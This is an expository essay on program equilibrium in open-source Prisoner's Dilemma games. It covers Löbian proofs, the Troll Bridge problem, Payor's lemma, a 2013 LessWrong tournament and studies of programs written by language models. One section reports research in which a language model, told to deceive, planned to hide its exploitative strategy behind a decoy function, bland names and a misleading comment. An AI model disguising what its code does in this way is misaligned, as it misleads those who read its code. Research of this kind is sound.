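The main objection to playing chicken comes from an example by Sam Eisenstat. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents its original form, in which an agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 gives 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always gives 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get 10", and otherwise takes action 2.

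PA is consistent, so action 1 would yield 10. The agent can't prove this because it would have to prove that PA is consistent, so it is reasonable for it to take action 2. Strangely, PA does prove Z, the sentence "if I take action 1, I get 0".

1. Suppose Z has a proof and the agent takes action 1.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10. Combined with the proof of Z, this gives a proof that the agent doesn't take action 1.
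3. But the agent does take it, and PA can verify this by checking the proof that the agent found. PA has now proved both that the agent takes action 1 and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
4. Action 1 therefore pays 0. So if Z has a proof, Z is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves Z.

Abram Demski's forum post *Troll Bridge* retells the example as a story and extends it to agents that play chicken. A traveller wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the traveller crosses for a bad reason. The traveller gets 10 for crossing safely, 0 for staying put and −10 for being blown up. It assigns probabilities to what might happen, and is certain of anything that PA proves. Under the chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays put if there is a tie. The only reason the troll counts as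 bad is the chicken rule.

1. Suppose PA proves "if the traveller crosses, it gets −10", and suppose the traveller crosses.
2. The traveller is certain that crossing pays −10, so it can't be crossing for the expected payoff. It must be crossing because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the traveller gets −10.
4. So if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it has a proof.

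The traveller stays put and gets 0, although the bridge was safe and the chicken rule would never have come into effect. It refuses to cross because it is certain it would be blown up, not because it has weighed a small risk against a large gain. It would refuse even if being blown up lost it only a millionth of a point.

Experience doesn't help much. Suppose the traveller sometimes crosses at random to see what happens, and the troll punishes those crossings too. According to the post, one kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop crossing. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logic, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

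One objection is that the result depends on an arbitrary detail, the traveller's default action. This proof would fail if the traveller crossed when there was a tie. Demski answers that the troll can also punish crossings that result from a tie. He adds that it would be worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

Another commenter finds the reasoning in the logical version sane. On this view, an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should not cross. Demski agrees that this reasoning isn't obviously absurd, but compares it to a mistake in chess. A player considering a move shouldn't reason "I'd have to be mad to play that, so my later moves would be terrible too", since the move might look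 mad only because the player always avoids it. The player has to work out the move's consequences first, without assuming madness.

The commenter asked for an example of this happening in chess, and Demski replied that he didn't claim such cases were common. He uses the bridge to test theories about what "if I did this" should mean, and he allows that the test may be too hard. That seems fair, since the troll punishes a particular way of reasoning, much as TrollBot punishes programs for defecting against DefectBot, and an agent could do well in most games without passing the test. But giving up the chicken rule because of the troll would bring back ordinary spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common.

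### Would a stronger proof system help?

PrudentBot solves one of its problems by consulting PA+1, but the same approach does not fix DIMCID's problem with spurious proofs, because Löb's theorem also holds for PA+1. If DIMCID searched for proofs in PA+1, with no limit on their length, then PA+1 would prove "if PA+1 proves that DIMCID defects, then DIMCID defects". By Löb's theorem, PA+1 would then prove that DIMCID defects, and DIMCID would again defect against everyone.

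A stronger proof system helps an observer. PA can't prove that an unlimited CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can. If CIMCIC used PA+1 for its own search, PA+1 could no longer prove this, and the observer would need PA+2. PrudentBot benefits from PA+1 because it uses PA+1 to reason about a different match, the one between its opponent and DefectBot. An agent that bases its decision on a proof about that same decision has the same difficulty whichever system it uses.

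### Payor's lemma

A more promising approach changes the first half of the conditional from "I cooperate" to "PA proves that I cooperate". It relies on a lemma named after James Payor:

**If PA proves □(□φ → φ) → φ, then PA proves φ.**

Löb's theorem starts from □φ → φ. The lemma starts from a stronger assumption, and its proof is shorter and needs no self-referential sentence.

1. If φ has a proof, then so does □φ → φ, because a sentence that is true anyway is still true under an extra condition. In symbols, □φ → □(□φ → φ).
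2. By the assumption, □(□φ → φ) leads to φ. So PA proves □φ → φ.
3. Since PA has proved □φ → φ, it can check that proof, and so it proves □(□φ → φ).
4. By the assumption again, PA proves φ.

Critch and colleagues had asked whether a proof that refers to itself could establish Löb's theorem without the self-referential sentence. The lemma doesn't answer that question, but it is enough for cooperation. Consider a program, here called PayorBot, that cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Given two PayorBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

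1. If B has a proof, then so does □A → B. The first program is looking for exactly this sentence, so it cooperates. PA can establish this from the code, so it proves □B → A.
2. In the same way, PA proves □A → B.
3. These are the two sentences that the programs are looking for. Both searches succeed, and the outcome is (C, C).

This works even if the two programs are written differently. Against DefectBot, PayorBot would need a proof that PA doesn't prove PayorBot's cooperation. Such a proof would show that PA is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it doesn't exist, and PayorBot defects.

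The same change repairs DIMCID, which then defects only if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent defects". For DIMCID to defect against CooperateBot, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of DIMCID's cooperation, which is again impossible. DIMCID therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, and it still defects against DefectBot. With a proof budget, the result is less certain. The search could find a spurious proof only if about k symbols were enough to rule out contradictions of about k symbols, which is the bounded consistency problem.

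After the change, Chooser still takes $10, but only because that is its default. If the last line of its code said "take 5", it would take $5. To see why, suppose its two searches use "if PA proves that Chooser takes 10" in place of "if Chooser takes 10", and likewise for 5. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the first search would succeed and Chooser would take 5. PA would also prove that Chooser takes 10, yet Chooser would get neither 0 nor 10, so the sentences in both searches would be false. Since PA can't prove its own consistency, it can't prove either sentence. The change therefore removes the ordinary proof along with the spurious one.

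## How do these programs fare in tournaments, in populations and when language models write them?

A proof can establish what two programs do when they play each other. A program's total score also depends on which opponents it faces, and players have often guessed wrong about which ones those would be. In a 2013 tournament, the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' source code.

### A tournament with visible source code

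The tournament took place on the forum LessWrong. Each of the 21 entrants submitted one program in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, which played a single game against each of the other 20. A program had ten seconds to return C or D. In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Mennen (2013) reported that Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points by choosing at random, with a bias towards defection. The programs in second and third place chose C or D with equal probability.

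Each pair met only once, so luck strongly affected the results. A reader reran the tournament 100 times, and the ranking changed. The table shows some of the entries.

| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBots, waited nine seconds and defected against everyone else | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponent after an extra check, and in the original run always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
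| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time, at random | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three entrants | CooperateBot | 24, 26 and 28 | about 26 each |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Looked for certain words in the opponent's code | 20 | 24.2 |

The three best programs in the reruns rarely cooperated. Nobody entered DefectBot, a program that always defects, but judging by selbram's program, it would probably have finished near the top. Another reader examined the programs that cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot too.

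DefectBot's result was due more to the field than to its own strategy, since a DefectBot would have earned little against working conditional cooperators. Besides the three CooperateBots, four entrants submitted programs that acted at random, and some of the more ambitious programs didn't work as intended. One entrant noticed before the deadline that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against its own copy, but submitted it anyway. selbram had expected many more simulators and much more mutual cooperation.

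### What fooled the entries

selbram's program exploited one by HonoreDB that took some precautions. HonoreDB's program ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. Otherwise it ran the opponent against itself and copied the result. HonoreDB suggested how this had failed, and selbram confirmed that the other program contained the check in step 2:

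1. To simulate a match against itself, HonoreDB's program had to generate its own source code. The first copy that such a program generates often works like the original without matching it character for character. Later copies do match the first one.
2. selbram's program checked whether its opponent's code reproduced itself exactly. In the simulation it received the generated copy, which passed, and it cooperated.
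3. In the real game it received the original, which failed, and it defected.

selbram had added the check to catch programs that didn't simulate their opponents properly, so the exploitation was partly an accident. It didn't require access to a clock or to the computer's memory. A small difference between the original text and the copy was enough to distinguish the simulation from the real game.

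Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBots to try to fool programs that judge an opponent by how it treats CooperateBots. OBot exploits TitForTatBot in the same way. The program's nine-second wait was meant to make simulators time out. A program that ran Quinn's program twice against anything but CooperateBot would exceed the ten-second limit and score 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. Quinn assumed that such a program would defect anyway, so the delay would lower a rival's score without lowering Quinn's. This assumption may have been wrong in at least one case, since HonoreDB's program timed out against Quinn's but had cooperated with selbram's constant defector.

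Holding back a rival makes sense only if players care about their rank. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players care about their own points, and several readers complained that a prize for first place had turned it into a different game. Such a prize also favours programs with erratic scores, like the coin-tossers, when each pair plays only once.

The last-placed program searched its opponent's text for keywords. It cooperated if it found "quine", or if it found neither "eval" nor "thread", which are commands that a simulator would use. DefectBot contains none of these words, so the program would cooperate with it. A more complicated defector could also get it to cooperate by mentioning "quine".

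Another entrant's program looked for the token "LightninRoy" to recognise copies of itself, and the entrant later invited future players to put that token in their own code. This is a looser version of CliqueBot's test that checks for one token instead of the full source code, so a defector can pass it by adding the token. The tournament never tested this check, because no program played a copy of itself.

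The dispute over CooperateBot affected the results too. The entrant nshepperd first wrote a program much like PrudentBot, then removed the condition about DefectBot because he thought exploiting CooperateBots would provoke programs that punish this. He regretted the change when three CooperateBots turned up, though it made little difference because his program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used "eval". One of the people who submitted CooperateBot had overestimated how well it would do. He had run a trial tournament with strategies proposed in the discussion, and CooperateBot did well because so many of them rewarded opponents for cooperating with it. Few of those strategies appeared in the real tournament.

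A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, drew eleven entries and used a repeated game in which programs could simulate each other before each move. Neither this format nor the 2013 one lets successful programs become more common. Some readers of the 2013 results had wanted that, arguing that a contest over many generations would measure how well a program does against other successful programs.

### Can CooperateBots let defectors in?

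Critics of FairBot made a similar argument in online replies to Barasz and colleagues. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot earns 2 like everyone else, so CooperateBots can become common by chance. Once there are enough of them, DefectBots can survive by exploiting them. PrudentBot would protect the whole population by exploiting CooperateBots itself.

With the standard payoffs, a DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and 0 from each FairBot. If a share c of the population are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots, a newly arrived DefectBot earns 3c on average, while everyone else earns about 2. DefectBots therefore spread when c is above 2/3.

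However, their success undermines itself. Let c, f and d be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and DefectBots. The average payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 2(c + f) − d
- FairBot: 2(c + f)
- DefectBot: 3c

FairBots earn more than CooperateBots while any DefectBots are present, so the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots falls. When it drops below two to one, DefectBots earn less than FairBots, and the ratio of DefectBots to FairBots starts to fall too.

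In replicator dynamics, a standard model of this process, each program's share grows in proportion to its current size, at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. If the population starts with 80% CooperateBots, 20% FairBots and a tiny number of DefectBots, the DefectBots increase to about 18% and then die out. This leaves about 45% CooperateBots and 55% FairBots, and everyone cooperates again.

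The argument is stronger for small populations, where chance could eliminate the last FairBot. DefectBots could then replace the CooperateBots permanently. PrudentBots would make this less likely, because a CooperateBot gets −1 from each of them, which puts it at a disadvantage from the start. But FairBots and PrudentBots all get 2 from each other, so FairBots could replace PrudentBots by chance, and CooperateBots could then spread.

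### Eight programs in competition

Duclaux and colleagues studied a richer population, made up of the eight programs in their library. They first computed every equilibrium of the game in which each player picks one of the eight, possibly at random. The equilibria fall into three groups:

| Group | Examples of a player's choice | Chance of mutual cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | DUPOC; or CooperateBot 2/3, TitForTatBot 2/9, DUPOC 1/9 | 100% | 2 |
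| Partial cooperation | CooperateBot 1/2, OBot 1/3, EBot 1/6 | about 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot; or DefectBot 2/3, OBot 1/3 | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. The 1/9 minimum comes from considering two exploiters against a mix of CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC.

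1. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two. To keep its average at or below 2, c can be at most 2/3. This is the same limit as in the argument about drift.
2. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DUPOC. To keep its average at or below 2, 2c + 3t can be at most 2.
3. The largest total for c and t that satisfies both limits is 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9. This leaves 1/9 for DUPOC.

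CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can thus be very common, but only if enough DUPOCs are around to make exploiting them unprofitable.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every mix of the eight programs equally likely, and let them evolve under replicator dynamics. All 1,000 reached full cooperation. In 955, DUPOC, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together, and in 8 only DUPOC was left. DUPOC's final share was never below about 15%.

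They repeated the simulation with other libraries. They also checked what happens to the original eight if DUPOC's undecided proofs about DBot and EBot fit its budget.

| Programs in the population | Starting populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| The eight without CUPOD | 100% |
| The eight | 100% |
| The eight, if the undecided proofs are short enough | 95.9% |
| The eight plus CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot | 97.5% |
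| Those ten plus CIMCIC and DIMDID | 100% |

DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except DUPOC, so DefectBot earns 3 against it while DUPOC earns 0. This helped keep some populations close to full defection for a very long time, and 23 were still there when the simulation ended. Adding CIMCIC, a second cooperator with different code, solved the problem. CIMCIC makes the same moves as DUPOC against all eight original programs, but DupocTrollBot checks for DUPOC's code and therefore cooperates with CIMCIC.

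Populations that stay near full defection do so because DUPOC is rare. A DUPOC among DefectBots earns 2 when it meets another DUPOC and 0 otherwise, so its advantage over them is tiny if such meetings almost never happen.

These simulations don't test the argument about drift. The model has no mutation, so a program that has died out can't return. It also has no chance fluctuations, so programs with equal payoffs keep the same relative shares. DUPOC's smallest final share, 15%, is not far above the 11% below which DefectBot or OBot could invade, and random changes might push it below that level. None of the libraries includes PrudentBot, so the simulations can't show whether exploiting CooperateBots would help.

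Duclaux and colleagues chose starting populations so that every mix of eight programs was equally likely, which means DefectBot made up more than half of the population in fewer than 1% of cases. The simulations therefore mostly show what happens when conditional cooperators are plentiful at the start. In a population where almost everyone defects, the first few cooperators could easily disappear by chance before they met each other.

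### Programs written by language models

Researchers chose the programs in the libraries because they produce interesting matches. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, instead had language models write the programs. They first tested whether the models could understand such code, using 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

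The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini from April 2025, judged 87.6% of the programs correctly. It still judged 84.2% correctly after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't relying mainly on labels such as "TitForTat". Smaller models depended more on such labels. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters fell from 75.1% to 65.6%, even when it reasoned step by step. All the models did worse on programs that act at random.

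A good score on the test doesn't mean that a model can choose safe partners. The test covers how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, and OBot exploits TitForTatBot even though TitForTatBot checks this first.

For the main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Two copies of the model played each other ten times, writing a new program each time. Before writing, each copy saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with access to each other's current code. The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defected. The researchers ran every pairing ten times and gave the models one of three goals:

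- to maximise their score
- to maximise it as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent
- to maximise it and mislead the opponent where that would help, including through the appearance of the code

The models with the cooperative goal lost a few points to the other two kinds. Those with the deceptive goal tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not do much better than them.

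Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that the opponent's code influenced each program's decisions most in the first game, and that this influence then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the language models writing them settled on variants of tit for tat. The models still reacted to their opponents' code, but between games, when they wrote the next program.

This makes the experiment weak evidence about conditional cooperators in a one-shot open-source game. With ten rounds, a program can cooperate first and then respond to the opponent's moves. In a single round it has no earlier moves to respond to, so it can condition its choice only on the opponent's code.

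### Hiding a strategy in plain sight

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour. In one game, a model with the deceptive goal identified a simple, predictable rule in its opponent's previous program. It planned a program that would work out the opponent's next move for each move it could make, then choose its own best move.

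The plan included instructions for concealing this. The program was supposed to contain an unused function called "naive_greedy_move", helper functions with bland names, and a comment describing the method as a slightly improved greedy rule. The published program keeps some of the bland names but has neither the decoy function nor the misleading comment. Even the full disguise would only have fooled a reader who trusted names and comments, because simulating a program or proving something about its behavior depends on what the code does.

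The model had copied the opponent's rule from the previous game into the program. The program predicted the opponent's moves from that copy and never read the current code it received, so its predictions would have been unreliable if the opponent had changed its rule.

The researchers then treated the three goals as competing types in a population and applied replicator dynamics to their average scores. In the Coin Game, the score-maximising models took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population with only the cooperative goal was stable, and so was one with only the deceptive goal. A stable population of this kind at most approximates a program equilibrium, because each type stands for an instruction that leads to many different programs, and a player who wrote a program specifically to beat them might still do better.

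### Similar programs, written separately

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran another experiment on CliqueBot's main fault, which is that it cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. They asked DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025, to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code is similar to their own. In each of ten runs, the model wrote two programs separately, and these played 20 rounds against each other. The programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

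Two independently written CliqueBots would almost certainly have defected throughout, so this is a large improvement. But it is unclear how much of the improvement came from measuring similarity. The model was also instructed to consider cooperating at first and to fall back on a strategy such as tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat players that start by cooperating would cooperate in every round without reading any code.

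The experiment also included no opponents designed to defect, so it doesn't show whether the programs can be exploited. Some of the suggested checks look unsafe. The instructions proposed counting the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" in the opponent's code, and perhaps cooperating with programs shorter than five lines. An opponent can change the word count without changing its moves, and DefectBot is one or two lines long. The program that came last in the 2013 tournament cooperated with DefectBot because of a similar check.
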